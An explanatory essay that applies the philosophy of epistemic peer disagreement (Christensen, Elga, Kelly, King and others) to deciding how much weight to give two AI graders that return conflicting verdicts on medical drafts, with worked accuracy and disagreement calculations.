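# Epistemic peerhood between evaluators: what it is and how to establish it for a class of outputs

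## What is an epistemic peer, and why does it matter for grading?

Epistemic peers are people who are equally well placed to answer a given question. If one of them has better evidence or reasons more reliably about that kind of question, she is the other's epistemic superior on that question, and the other is her inferior. The terms come from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and rational belief. Gary Gutting wrote about epistemic peers in a 1982 book on religious belief, and since the early 2000s philosophers have used the idea to ask what you should do with your opinion when someone equally well placed disagrees.

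The puzzle now arises in practice because researchers and companies use AI models to grade the work of other AI models, and two graders can return opposite verdicts on the same piece of work. Somebody then has to decide whether to trust one over the other. Counting them equally assumes that they are equally trustworthy, which could be false.

### The restaurant case

The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people have dinner and agree to tip 20% and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and the other that it is $45. They have done this many times before and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right as often as the other. Tonight neither is more tired or has had noticeably more wine than the other, and neither feels surer than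 usual about this sum.

Christensen thinks the first friend should lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45 until she regards the two answers as about equally likely. This doesn't commit her to $44. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains that the friends compromise on how confident to be in each answer, rather than averaging the answers.

The arithmetic case is unusually simple, so Christensen adds one that takes some judgement as well as calculation. Two meteorologists who trained together and have equally good forecasting records apply their models to the same data. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain, the other at 45%. He thinks each should still move towards the other's estimate.

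### Moving towards a peer or standing firm

Christensen's answer is an example of the conciliatory view that one should move towards a peer's opinion on learning that the peer disagrees. This is because everyone sometimes misreads evidence, and a peer's disagreement is a sign that one may have done so this time.

On the equal-weight view, the best-known form of the conciliatory view, a peer's opinion counts for exactly as much as one's own. Ferrari and Pedersen give the usual formula in *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*. If one person's degree of confidence in a claim is *x* and the other's is *y*, both should move to (*x* + *y*)/2, so that 0.8 and 0.2 meet at 0.5. For people who simply believe or disbelieve, the equivalent is to suspend judgement. The formula is only a first approximation. In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines reaching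 0.92 confidence in a claim, then learning that a peer who reasoned in much the same way reached 0.91. Averaging would lower his confidence slightly, but he thinks it should rise above 0.92, because the peer's result is evidence that he reasoned well.

The best-known argument for equal weight comes from Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Two friends judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and each starts out believing that the other is just as good a judge. Suppose that in every disagreement one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right. After a hundred disagreements, she could expect to have been right in about seventy and could conclude that she is much the better judge, even though she had checked her opinions only against her friend's. Elga finds that absurd and infers that she was never entitled to be more than 50% confident.

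On the steadfast view, by contrast, one may sometimes keep one's opinion even though a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that what is rational depends on who read the evidence correctly, so a person who got it right may keep her opinion while her peer ought to change his. Peter van Inwagen appealed to private insight, a grasp of a question that one can have without being able to put it into words. The view is also attractive partly because the alternative seems to leave us with few convictions, since intelligent and well-informed people disagree about almost everything of interest in politics and philosophy and would all have to give way to one another. Christensen notes that even opponents of the conciliatory view typically concede the restaurant case. They deny that its lesson carries over to other disagreements.

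Both the steadfast and the conciliatory view require a prior rating of the other person. A steadfast philosopher will still defer to a forecaster who has better data, and a conciliatory one will still ignore a friend who is plainly drunk. According to Christensen, all parties accept that the right response depends on how one evaluates the person who disagrees. They disagree about whether that evaluation may use one's own reasoning about the disputed question.

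Whether someone counts as a peer can greatly affect how much their disagreement should change our view. Elga relies entirely on this judgement to answer the worry that the equal-weight view would make us abandon our convictions. He argues that political opponents usually don't regard each other as peers. In his example, Ann disagrees with Beth about abortion and also thinks Beth is wrong on most related questions. Ann therefore doesn't expect Beth to be as likely as she is to get abortion right, so the equal-weight view doesn't require her to meet Beth halfway.

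The literature offers limited help with reaching such a judgement. Elga separates the question of how good an advisor is from the question of what to do with her opinion once you know that. He addresses only the second, and sets the first aside as "a huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". Most writing on disagreement also starts from people who already recognise each other as peers. This is harmless in examples about imaginary diners, because the author can stipulate their track records, but peerhood between real graders can't be stipulated.

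### Higher-order evidence

The friend's announcement of $45 is evidence about whether the first friend did her sum properly. It adds no information about the bill, which both of them can see. Philosophers call this kind of evidence higher-order evidence, because it is about how reliable one's own judgement is rather than about the question itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives an example that involves no disagreement. A pilot, Aisha, calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the sufferer still feels lucid. She knows that pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude gives her a reason to distrust her arithmetic, though it is not evidence about how much fuel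 is in the tank. Someone reading the same gauges from the ground would not have that reason for doubt. Many philosophers think that Aisha should become much less confident that she has enough fuel. Others hold that she should still believe it, because the gauges do in fact support it.

Definitions of "epistemic peer" vary. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes evidence about whether one responds reliably to evidence from evidence about which opinions one's evidence supports. In an interview with the online philosophy magazine 3:16, Christensen says he now favours a definition based on reliability, which is more useful for grading. Peerhood matters because a second grader's contrary verdict is a reason to doubt the first grader's, and the strength of that reason depends on how reliable the second grader is.

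### What an AI grader does

An AI grader is a language model that receives an output, such as another model's answer to a patient, and returns a verdict on it using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), for example, used one to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, all on medical topics. The rubrics contained 41,180 criteria in total, with a median of twelve per summary. Most criteria described content that a good answer should include, and the rest described content that it should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked each criterion as met or not met in a separate request, following instructions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which clinicians wrote the rubrics.

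Evaluators use rubrics mostly to grade at scale. Review by clinicians remains the gold standard, as Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Rubrics Fail*, but there are never enough clinicians. A rubric also gives the grader a more definite task than just asking whether an answer is good, but it limits what the grader can catch. Farrow and colleagues planted single clinical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and had a grader score both versions under the same rubric. On all three medical benchmarks they tried, the most common result was an identical score. A verdict under a rubric is therefore a judgement about the criteria, which may differ from a careful doctor's judgement of the answer.

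Careful doctors do not always agree with each other either. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench for Japan, two physicians marked the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.512. Farrow and colleagues recruited clinical reviewers to judge whether a planted error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of each case agreed on 81 of 117 cases.

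AI graders also disagree, sometimes consistently in one direction. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares two graders on the answers of eleven models. One, a strict judge built on GPT-5.1, marked fewer criteria as met than the other did for all eleven models. In the restaurant case, at least one friend must have made a mistake, but two graders can disagree because one applies a tougher standard throughout, which is not obviously a mistake.

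### Peers on what?

People are epistemic peers only with respect to a particular kind of question. Elga notes that you might count an advisor as a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia, and Christensen calls his diners peers "for the sort of epistemic endeavor under consideration". Their record with restaurant bills is no evidence of which of them to believe about the weather.

Some experimental evidence supports this point for AI graders. Farrow and colleagues gave three models of different size and ability 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one plausible but false one, and recorded how often each model scored the correct answer higher. The models' results differed substantially under a single all-purpose rubric, but less under rubrics that listed particular facts to look for. Since the models and answers were the same, how nearly equal the models were as graders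 depended on the rubric.

A claim that two graders are peers is incomplete without the class of outputs, meaning the defined set of items on which to compare them, and the rubric they apply to it. Changing the boundaries of the class can change whether the graders are peers. For example, one grader might be right about 95% of answers on drug doses and 85% of answers on when to see a doctor, while a second grader has the reverse figures. They are equally accurate on an even mixture of the two topics, but one of them is clearly better on either topic alone.

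### Graders A and B

Suppose a service drafts replies to patients' medical questions, and two AI graders, A and B, check each draft before it goes out. Both receive the question, the draft and the same rubric, and each marks the draft as fit or unfit to send. They usually agree. But one draft advises someone with a headache to take paracetamol and gives the right dose, without mentioning that many cold remedies also contain it. A marks this draft fit and B marks it unfit.

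The person who runs the service sees the two conflicting verdicts from outside, whereas each diner was a party to the disagreement. She also has less room for indecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes disagreement about what to believe, where suspending judgement is a real option, from disagreement about what to do, where it isn't. While she is undecided about sending the reply, it goes unsent. Even if she gives the two verdicts equal weight, she still needs a rule for what happens to the draft.

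She doesn't know whether A and B are peers until someone compares them. This may not be a serious obstacle, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that not knowing who is better placed plausibly calls for the same response as knowing that both are equally well placed. Similarly, if two people's weight mattered and nobody could tell who was heavier, one would treat them alike. But A and B will mark as many drafts as anyone gives them, so she can find out whether they are peers if she knows what she is trying to measure.

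For neither verdict to deserve more weight than the other, A and B would have to be epistemic peers. Philosophers who write on disagreement usually define peers in one of two ways. On the virtues account, peers have the same relevant evidence and are equal in general traits such as intelligence, care and freedom from bias. On the likelihood account, they are equally likely to be right about the question, judged either before the dispute or on the assumption that they disagree. A third possibility, which is not an established definition in that literature but could be called the dispositionalist account, is that peers have matching dispositions to respond to each other's verdicts.

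## Does having the same epistemic virtues make two evaluators peers?

The virtues account of peerhood is the oldest. In his 1982 book, Gutting counted people as epistemic peers if they were equal in epistemic virtues, the qualities that make someone good at finding out what is true. *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Simpson, 2013) gives Gutting's examples as intelligence, perspicacity, honesty and thoroughness.

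Kelly's 2005 definition requires peers to be equal in virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias, and adds that they must be equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on the question. A detective who hasn't read the case file is not the peer of an equally clever detective who has. Later definitions differ mainly in how strict they are. The philosopher Catherine Elgin also requires the same training and background assumptions, whereas Christensen accepts approximate equality.

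The account is appealing partly because one can assess people's traits before they disagree. A patient choosing between two doctors can ask where each trained and whether either earns a commission on the treatment, without having an opinion about the illness. Traits also explain why some people are right more often than others. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, suggests that philosophers include intelligence and intellectual virtue in their definitions because these qualities usually make people reliable judges of evidence.

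Sometimes traits may be the only available evidence of peerhood. Simpson imagines two friends who each think the other is wrong on almost every question related to religion. Neither can compare their past records on religion without assuming that her own views are correct. But each can still see that the other is intelligent, thoughtful and well informed. Simpson thinks that some virtues may carry over from one subject to another, which would give the friends a reason to regard each other as peers even about religion. People can be biased about who seems intelligent, but they can make this judgement without first agreeing about religion.

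### King's argument that peers are rare

King doubts that many people meet the definition. He is responding to the sceptical argument that we should suspend judgement about a great deal, because recognised peers often disagree with us about things we care about and we should suspend judgement when they do. Most of the literature debates whether suspending judgement is the right response to such disagreement, but King denies that recognised peers disagree very often.

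He lists four conditions for such a disagreement:

- The two people really disagree, rather than using a word in different senses.
- They have the same relevant evidence.
- They are equally disposed to respond to that evidence appropriately.
- They have good reason to think that all of this is true.

King thinks people often meet the condition of real disagreement, but that each of the other conditions is fairly hard to meet and meeting them all together is even harder.

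King begins with a narrow conception of evidence, on which only arguments that people can put into words count. Even then, two veteran philosophers who specialise in the same problem will know most of the same arguments but not all of them. To make their evidence identical, he has to imagine a pair who read the same books and articles, go to the same conferences and log their hours of study until the logs match. Hardly anyone does this. If intuitions and experiences also count as evidence, even this pair may not have the same evidence. Suppose one has the intuition that free will is incompatible with determinism and the other has the opposite intuition. Each can describe the intuition to the other, but describing it doesn't give the other person the same evidence.

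The condition about dispositions is complicated because many things affect how well someone handles evidence. King mentions logical skill, eyesight, carefulness, honesty and beliefs about which newspapers to trust. People don't have to match on all of these, since their differences may cancel out. If Scott is better at logic and Tim is better at reading instruments, they may still be equally reliable, but we can't assume so. The most direct check would be to compare their track records, which King says are often hard to come by.

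King's condition concerns how people respond to evidence, not how they respond to each other's verdicts. Two doctors could be equally good at reading scans even if one gives way whenever a colleague contradicts her and the other never does. They would satisfy King's condition, but they wouldn't be peers on the dispositionalist account, which compares how people react to disagreement. Axel Gelfert proposes a further requirement, that peers have a comparable degree of reflective awareness.

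King limits his claim to questions of at least moderate complexity. Two students on the first day of an organic chemistry course may well have the same evidence, because they have hardly any. He also considers the objection that his standards are too strict. We call a table flat although it has tiny bumps, so perhaps we should call people peers despite small differences between them. King replies that his standards were already fairly lenient, since he used the narrowest conception of evidence and allowed different strengths to offset each other. He adds that if we relaxed them further, someone could reasonably ignore a peer's disagreement. Suppose two detectives share all their evidence except the clue that proves the defendant guilty, which only one of them has. They are peers on the relaxed standard, but the detective who has the clue can reasonably ignore the other's disagreement.

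The same could happen with the draft about paracetamol. If grader A lacked the information that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, that gap alone could explain its verdict, however similar the two graders were otherwise.

On the whole, though, King's argument is weaker for AI graders than for people. A and B receive exactly the same question, draft and rubric, so on the narrow conception of evidence, they match more closely than philosophers who keep logs of their reading. Their underlying models did learn different things in training, which play a role rather like a person's background beliefs. If background beliefs count as evidence, graders that run on different models will almost never have the same evidence. But King points out that background beliefs can instead count as dispositions, which don't have to be the same and only have to make the two people equally reliable. This is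 the more practical choice for graders, since nobody can list everything a model learned in training, but anyone with enough marked drafts can check how often its verdicts are right. King found such track records scarce among people, but they are fairly easy to produce for graders.

### Peers within a domain

Simpson agrees that exact equality is unlikely on complicated questions, but he draws a different lesson from this. He too ties peerhood to a domain, and he notes that domains differ in how many abilities they require. If two friends disagree about whether they had sandwiches or sushi at lunch last week, only memory matters. If they disagree about socialised healthcare, they need intelligence, conceptual subtlety, patience, impartiality and more. They will also have read more than they can recall or share. It would be remarkable if they were equal in all these respects.

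Simpson denies that each friend may keep her opinion about healthcare just because the person contradicting her isn't strictly a peer. You can know that two people are unequal without knowing which of them is better placed. To treat someone as an epistemic inferior, you need a positive reason to think she is worse placed than you, and that reason can't simply assume that you are right about the disputed question.

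King's position is close to this. He warns that disagreement can still undermine our beliefs even though peers are rare, because it is often unclear whose evidence or judgement is better. He finds it plausible that a belief isn't rational if you know that someone disagrees and have no reason to think you are more likely to be correct.

If Simpson and King are right, people rarely meet the virtues account's condition for peerhood, and many who don't should still respond to each other much as peers would. Simpson takes this as a reason to look for a different definition.

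### Peers who reason differently

Another response to the rarity of peers is to let them differ in some respect that doesn't matter. Elgin (2018), as discussed by Lougheed (2019), argues that two scientists can be peers and still disagree, because they may have the same reasoning abilities but different reasoning styles. This would make peers easier to find and would explain how equally able people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

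Lougheed sees merits in the proposal but thinks that people with different reasoning styles are unlikely to be peers, because the difference in style could explain away their disagreement. Disagreement with a peer is worrying because nothing about the two people seems to account for it, so either of them could be the one who made a mistake. If a difference in style explains the disagreement, it is less puzzling.

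However, an explanation of a disagreement doesn't always tell you who is right. Suppose A checks each draft for false statements, while B starts with what the patient might do after reading it. That would explain why only B objected to the paracetamol draft, which contains no false statement but leaves out a warning. It would also be a reason to trust B on this draft, because B's style is better suited to finding omissions. A's style might be better for drafts that state the wrong dose. If the two kinds of fault were equally common and equally serious, the graders could be equally reliable over the whole class. Lougheed's objection is therefore strongest when somebody can say which style suits the disputed item. Otherwise, the difference in style is no reason to prefer either verdict.

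### From general ability to a particular task

Kelly's definition applies to a particular question, but the virtues it lists are general, and people who are equally intelligent and careful can still differ in how good they are at one task.

In *Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Kenyon (2020), a philosopher, considers himself better placed than Linus Pauling on one topic, the health benefits of huge doses of vitamin C. Pauling won a Nobel Prize and knew far more about molecular biology, but he became convinced that the doses were beneficial and kept to this view although research didn't bear it out. Kenyon has read some of the studies and accepts their results. He also says that Andrew Wakefield, who lost his medical licence after fraudulent research that linked vaccines to autism, would be by far the better judge of the symptoms of a hernia, but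 not of whether to vaccinate a child.

Kenyon thinks philosophers overlook such cases because they tend to treat philosophical ability as a single quantity of smartness. Elgin, for instance, called David Lewis a far better philosopher than herself and inferred that he was her superior on whether other possible worlds are real. Kenyon replies that philosophy takes so many different skills that no competent philosopher is better than another at all of them. A general ranking is therefore weak evidence of who is better placed to answer a narrow question.

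General ability can also be irrelevant. In King's example, a golfer's caddy has an IQ ten points lower than the golfer's but is better at reading short putts. If they disagree about which way the ball will break, the golfer should regard the caddy as his superior.

AI models raise the same problem, because a general test score is an average. Two models with the same score can differ widely on the topics a service handles, much as two graders with the same overall accuracy can differ on drug doses. Conversely, a rubric that lists the facts to look for can bring graders of unequal general ability closer together, as it did for Farrow and colleagues' three models.

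A defender of the virtues account can reply that only the virtues relevant to the task matter. King takes this view. He imagines two people who disagree about whether an argument is valid, where the argument depends on claims about what would have happened if things had been different. One of them is slightly more intelligent and slightly better at logic in general, but they are equally good at this kind of logic. King thinks they plausibly meet his condition that peers have equally good dispositions. The same reply applies to Pauling, who had the virtues of a great scientist but lacked the relevant one, openness to evidence about vitamin C.

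This reply handles the examples, but it loses part of the account's appeal. One can tell that a doctor is careful without knowing how often she is right about headaches. It is much harder to tell whether a grader is good at noticing missing warnings in advice about medicines without giving it such advice and counting how many it notices. The more narrowly one describes a virtue, the more measuring it resembles measuring accuracy, which is what one would do under the likelihood account anyway.

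An ability can sometimes be tested separately from the task it helps with. Good eyesight helps people tell whether a distant animal is a dog or a sheep, and an optician can test it without any dogs or sheep. The eye test is informative because we understand how eyesight contributes to recognising animals. We don't have a comparable understanding of how a model's score on a medical exam relates to its skill as a grader, so someone would have to test that connection by checking the model's verdicts.

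A grader's traits also help predict whether its record will hold when the task changes, because they help explain why it was right. Suppose two graders have the same record, but one recognises dangerous advice while the other has learned that dangerous drafts in this service tend to be short. They would be equally accurate until the service started writing longer drafts, when the second would start to miss dangerous ones.

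### Murcia Carbonell's case against AI peers

All these definitions were written with people in mind, and it isn't obvious that words such as "thoughtful" apply to a language model. Murcia Carbonell (2024), in *¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?*, asks whether an AI system that produces something like opinions could be a person's epistemic peer. He includes ChatGPT among such systems, but his main example is Google Maps, which produces something like an opinion about the best route. He requires three conditions for peerhood: equal access to the evidence, equal cognitive virtue and full disclosure, meaning that both parties share all their evidence and arguments.

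Murcia Carbonell thinks AI can meet the condition about evidence. In his example, Google Maps and a taxi driver called Javier each work out the fastest way to the airport. Maps draws on live traffic data and enormous records of past journeys, but Javier could also learn about the traffic by listening to the radio or phoning another driver. Maps gets the information faster, but Murcia Carbonell considers that irrelevant.

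He concedes that AI would fail the condition about cognitive virtue if one looked inside the system. It has no human brain and doesn't understand what it says. It also has to be biased, in the sense that a learning system needs built-in assumptions to generalise well from its data. (This differs from the partiality Kelly had in mind.) But he thinks it is enough to look at results. You can't tell from a stack of clean plates whether a person or a dishwasher cleaned them. Similarly, if an AI system is right as reliably as a person, one can treat their abilities as equivalent.

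Murcia Carbonell supports this step with the principle that B is A's peer on a claim if B is as likely as A to be right about it. He has in effect left the virtues account for the likelihood account. AI passes his test of virtue because he has replaced the virtues with a track record.

He rejects AI as a peer because of full disclosure. Some philosophers think disclosure matters only for having a proper disagreement, and not for being a peer. Murcia Carbonell disagrees, because he thinks a peer must be able to show how her abilities led to this particular belief. He gives three reasons why AI can't do so:

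- Nobody can trace how a deep-learning system reaches its answers.
- The system doesn't know anything about its subject, because it manipulates symbols without understanding them.
- It doesn't really assert anything, because asserting a claim involves standing by it and defending it, whereas the system returns whatever opinion is statistically most accepted and may answer the same question differently the next time.

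He is willing to call such a system a "doxastic peer", one whose outputs resemble a person's opinions, but not an epistemic peer.

### How his premises hold up against current models

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that check findings against several sources, review their own intermediate reasoning and backtrack when they find a conflict, so the claim that AI can't support its answers is out of date. After a model has learned from large collections of text, developers train it further, including by rewarding some answers over others. This changes which answers it gives, so it is also misleading to say that a current model just returns the most popular opinion.

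The claim that nobody can trace the answers has held up better. Many models now write out their reasoning step by step, but Marchal and colleagues at Google warn that this text may be a rationalisation after the fact rather than a faithful record of what produced the answer. Other researchers are trying to trace the computation inside models directly. Marchal and colleagues hope that auditors could one day use such methods to check how a model weighed its evidence, which implies that they can't yet do so in general. If grader B writes that it marked the draft unfit because of the missing warning, that may not be what led to its verdict.

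However, peers probably don't need to disclose their reasoning. Christensen's diners did their sums in their heads, and they count as peers before either shows the other any working. People also can't always disclose their reasons fully. If intuitions count as evidence, King's argument implies that people can't share all their evidence. Simpson doubts, too, that people are good at detecting their own reasoning errors by introspection. Requiring full disclosure would therefore exclude many human peers as well. Disclosure is still very useful after a disagreement, since it can reveal who made the mistake.

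Better models wouldn't refute the claim that AI neither knows nor asserts anything, because the claim depends on what knowing and asserting are. But it may not matter much for grading. The person who runs the service uses a verdict as evidence about a draft, and the verdict can be good evidence even if the grader understands nothing. Two thermostats can be equally accurate without knowing anything, and Murcia Carbonell himself says that a thermostat is a good measure of a room's temperature.

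His worry about inconsistent answers is more relevant to graders, and inconsistency is easy to check for. If A marks the same draft fit in the morning and unfit in the afternoon, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

### A category of their own, or virtues judged by behaviour?

Others avoid the question of whether AI meets the definition by giving it a separate status. Hirmiz (2024), in *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, argues that AI systems that advise doctors are not their superiors, inferiors or peers, and proposes calling them "epistemic nudges". Hirmiz intends the category to help settle how to handle disagreements between a clinician and the system, and who is responsible if a decision harms a patient. A separate category makes sense for that purpose, because a hospital can't hold software responsible for a bad decision the way it can hold a doctor responsible.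 But it doesn't help with A and B, because calling them both nudges doesn't settle whether one deserves more weight than the other.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, is sceptical of inventing new concepts for AI or stretching old ones to fit it. He accepts that concepts such as testimony don't literally apply to current systems, which probably have no intention to communicate. He suggests treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier when this helps to answer a question about it, while remembering that the comparison is only a model. Using this approach, one could ask whether A and B would be peers if they were two people with the same evidence and the same records, without claiming that either is thoughtful. The comparison will be more useful for traits such as reliability, which carries over easily from people to software, than for traits such as sincerity,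 which may not.

Marchal and colleagues take a more direct route and define the virtues by what a system does. They propose three marks of a trustworthy AI agent:

- **Competence** includes telling established fact apart from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up to date as information changes.
- **Falsifiability** means that the agent lays out its evidence and reasoning so that others can check them, and says what would make its conclusion wrong.
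- **Virtuous behaviour** includes avoiding false statements, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge and revising one's views to make them more accurate.

An agent that reliably behaves in these ways counts as virtuous, whatever its internal states. Current models don't yet meet this standard. Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident and often misjudge what they know. They also say that today's agents aren't truth-seeking in their own right, because these agents pursue accuracy mainly when something else, such as a training reward, prompts them to.

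These marks describe when an agent is good enough to trust, not whether two agents are equally good. Both graders could be good enough to trust while one is much better than the other, or they could be equally good and both fall short. Marchal and colleagues expect that trustworthy agents will sometimes contradict each other, and suggest that a third agent could then examine both agents' records and decide between them.

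Several of these virtues come close to accuracy when they are defined by behaviour. A grader that avoids false statements, for example, will mostly give correct verdicts. Honesty about one's limits is less closely tied to accuracy. Suppose graders A and B are both right about 90% of drafts, but B usually says it is unsure on the drafts it gets wrong, while A sounds equally confident every time. The person running the service could catch most of B's mistakes by sending its doubtful cases to a clinician, but she couldn't do this with A. Their accuracy alone would suggest they are peers, but B would be more useful.

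## Does being equally likely to be right make two evaluators peers?

On the likelihood account, intelligence and care matter only insofar as they affect how likely someone is to be right. In the version Elga uses, you count a friend as your peer about a claim if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken.

Elga defines what it is to *count* someone as a peer, because people have to go by their assessment of an advisor even when that assessment is wrong. The person who runs the service is in the same position, since she can only act on her evidence about whether A and B are equally likely to be right.

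Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, supports the likelihood account with an example. Somebody asks you and Alex, a professional mathematician who is generally a better reasoner than you, what 4 × 12 is. On the virtues account, Alex is your superior on this question. But you are just as likely as Alex to say 48, so it seems wrong to say that Alex is better placed to answer. A defender of the virtues account could reply that you both have enough of the relevant skill, but "enough" seems to mean enough to be equally likely to be right.

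### Is there a correct verdict?

Two graders can be equally likely to be right only if there is a correct answer. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) makes this explicit with the notion of Accuracy-Peerhood, on which two people are accuracy peers about a claim if they are in an equally good position to have accurate beliefs about it. This is broader than Elga's definition, because "equally good position" could mean either an equal chance of being right or equality in evidence, intelligence and so on.

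Justin contrasts accuracy with rationality. Two people who start from different assumptions could both reason well and still reach different conclusions. In his main example, though, two equally good copy-editors check the same article, and one finds 76 mistakes while the other finds 70. Their magazine's strict style guide usually allows only one correct way to edit a text, so at least one of them must have miscounted. Without the style guide, they might both have edited the article sensibly.

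A rubric is supposed to do the same for graders, but may not settle every case. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the labels that 13 language models and several people gave to the same texts. It counts a text as clear if two people gave it the same label and as ambiguous if they didn't. In the studies where human coding was more reliable, the models' average agreement with another human coder was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the ambiguous texts. This suggests much of the disagreement came from unclear texts or instructions, although people can also disagree because a correct label is easy to miss.

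If the rubric doesn't say whether a missing warning makes a draft unfit, A and B could both be applying it reasonably when they disagree about paracetamol. Such drafts would have no right verdict, so neither grader could be right about them more often than the other. The person who runs the service could make the rubric more precise or leave these drafts out of the class.

### Peers with different strengths

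The likelihood account makes peers easier to find than the virtues account, because people can be equally likely to be right for different reasons. Cocchiaro and Frances wrote in 2021 about peers who differ epistemically. Justin agrees with them that accuracy peers exist in real disagreements, not just in philosophers' examples.

In an earlier talk, *Epistemically different epistemic peers*, Cocchiaro (2019) connects this idea to a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities and update them rationally on different information. He proved that their new opinions must be the same if those opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. Cocchiaro argues that these people are peers, and that their case counts against the steadfast view and shows the limits of some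 conciliatory views.

Averaging, one conciliatory response, can go wrong when peers have different evidence. Suppose two doctors both think a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection. Each then sees a different test result, which takes one of them to 80% and the other to 40%. If the tests err independently and both doctors know how each reached their figure, they should both end up at about 73%, not at the midpoint of 60%. The first result favours infection by four to one and the second counts against it by three to two, so the combined odds are eight to three in favour of infection.

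A and B see the same material, so neither has test results that the other lacks. They could still be peers with different strengths. For example, A might be better at noticing wrong doses and B at noticing missing warnings.

### From accuracy to disagreements

Elga's definition applies to cases where two people disagree, whereas an accuracy score also covers outputs on which the graders agree. But if each output has one correct verdict, graders who are equally accurate on a class are also equally likely to be right across all their disagreements in it.

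To see why, let *c* be the number of outputs that both graders get right, *a* the number that only A gets right, and *b* the number that only B gets right. A is right about *c* + *a* outputs and B about *c* + *b*, so if those totals are equal, *a* = *b*. The graders disagree whenever only one of them is right and agree whenever both are, so *a* is the number of disagreements in which A is right and *b* is the number in which B is right.

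If the only verdicts are pass and fail, the graders agree whenever they are both wrong. Exactly one of them is therefore right whenever they disagree, and each is right in half of those cases. With more than two possible verdicts, the graders could disagree and both be wrong, as the two diners would be if the correct share were $44. They would still be equally likely to be right when they disagree, but each would be right in less than half of those cases.

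When two equally accurate evaluators disagree, each is equally likely to be right, however much their errors overlap. Suppose A and B each misjudge 100 of 1,000 drafts. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 200 drafts and each is right on 100 of them. If they share 50 mistakes, they disagree on 100 drafts and each is right on 50. If they share every mistake, they never disagree. Overlap does matter when combining a panel's verdicts, because shared errors are harder to outvote.

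Overlap also matters when the graders are only nearly equal. With pass-or-fail verdicts, A's chance of being right in a disagreement is

1/2 + (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) / (2 × the rate of disagreement).

Suppose A is wrong about 90 of 1,000 drafts, B is wrong about 100, and they share 85 of these mistakes. Their accuracies are almost the same, at 91% and 90%. But they disagree about only 20 drafts, and A is right about 15 of them. So when they disagree, A is three times as likely as B to be right.

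Cosker-Rowland considers the objection that nobody is ever exactly as likely as you are to be right, and replies that people can still be approximately your peers. That seems reasonable if approximate peers are about equally likely to be right when they disagree. Two graders can have about the same overall accuracy without meeting this condition, especially if they rarely disagree.

### Peers on the class, but not on each kind of conflict

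Even exact equality across a class can hide large differences within it. Suppose the service has 2,000 drafts, half of them good and half bad. A passes 90% of the good drafts and fails 90% of the bad ones. B is more lenient, so it passes 99% of the good drafts but fails only 81% of the bad ones. Both are right about 1,800 drafts, or 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth. This means that among good drafts, A is no more likely to be wrong where B is wrong, and likewise among bad drafts. They would then disagree as follows:

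| | A passes, B fails | A fails, B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 9 (A is right) | 99 (B is right) |
| Bad drafts | 81 (B is right) | 171 (A is right) |
| Total | 90 | 270 |

Each grader is right in 180 of the 360 disagreements, so they are peers on the class as a whole. But the person who runs the service can see which grader passed the draft, and the graders are not peers on either kind of conflict. When A passes a draft and B fails it, B is right in 81 of 90 cases. When A fails a draft and B passes it, A is right in 171 of 270.

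A passed the paracetamol draft and B failed it. If these were the graders' real figures, and she knew nothing else about the draft, she should be 90% confident that B was right. If she counted A and B as peers and gave their verdicts equal weight, she would be only 50% confident.

Elga makes a similar point about people. Suppose you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think clearly in hot weather. If you disagree on a very hot day, you should be fairly confident that she is mistaken, even if she is generally as good a judge as you are. Elga therefore refines the equal-weight view to say that you should go by how likely you would have thought you were to be right in these circumstances, rather than by your overall rating of your friend. Which grader passed the draft is one such circumstance.

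An uneven split doesn't by itself show that one grader is better, though, because it can also arise when most drafts are good. Suppose both graders passed 90% of good drafts and failed 90% of bad ones, again with independent errors, and nine in ten drafts were good. Whichever grader passed a disputed draft would be right 90% of the time. A and B differ from those graders because the reliability of a disputed verdict also depends on which of them gives it. In the example with 2,000 drafts, a fail that the other grader disputes is right 90% of the time if it comes from B, but only 63% if it comes from A.

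The proportion of bad drafts also affects whether A and B are peers. If only one draft in ten were bad, A would still be 90% accurate, but B's accuracy would rise to 97.2%, because B is so good at passing good drafts. This could happen just because the service started writing better drafts, without any change in either grader.

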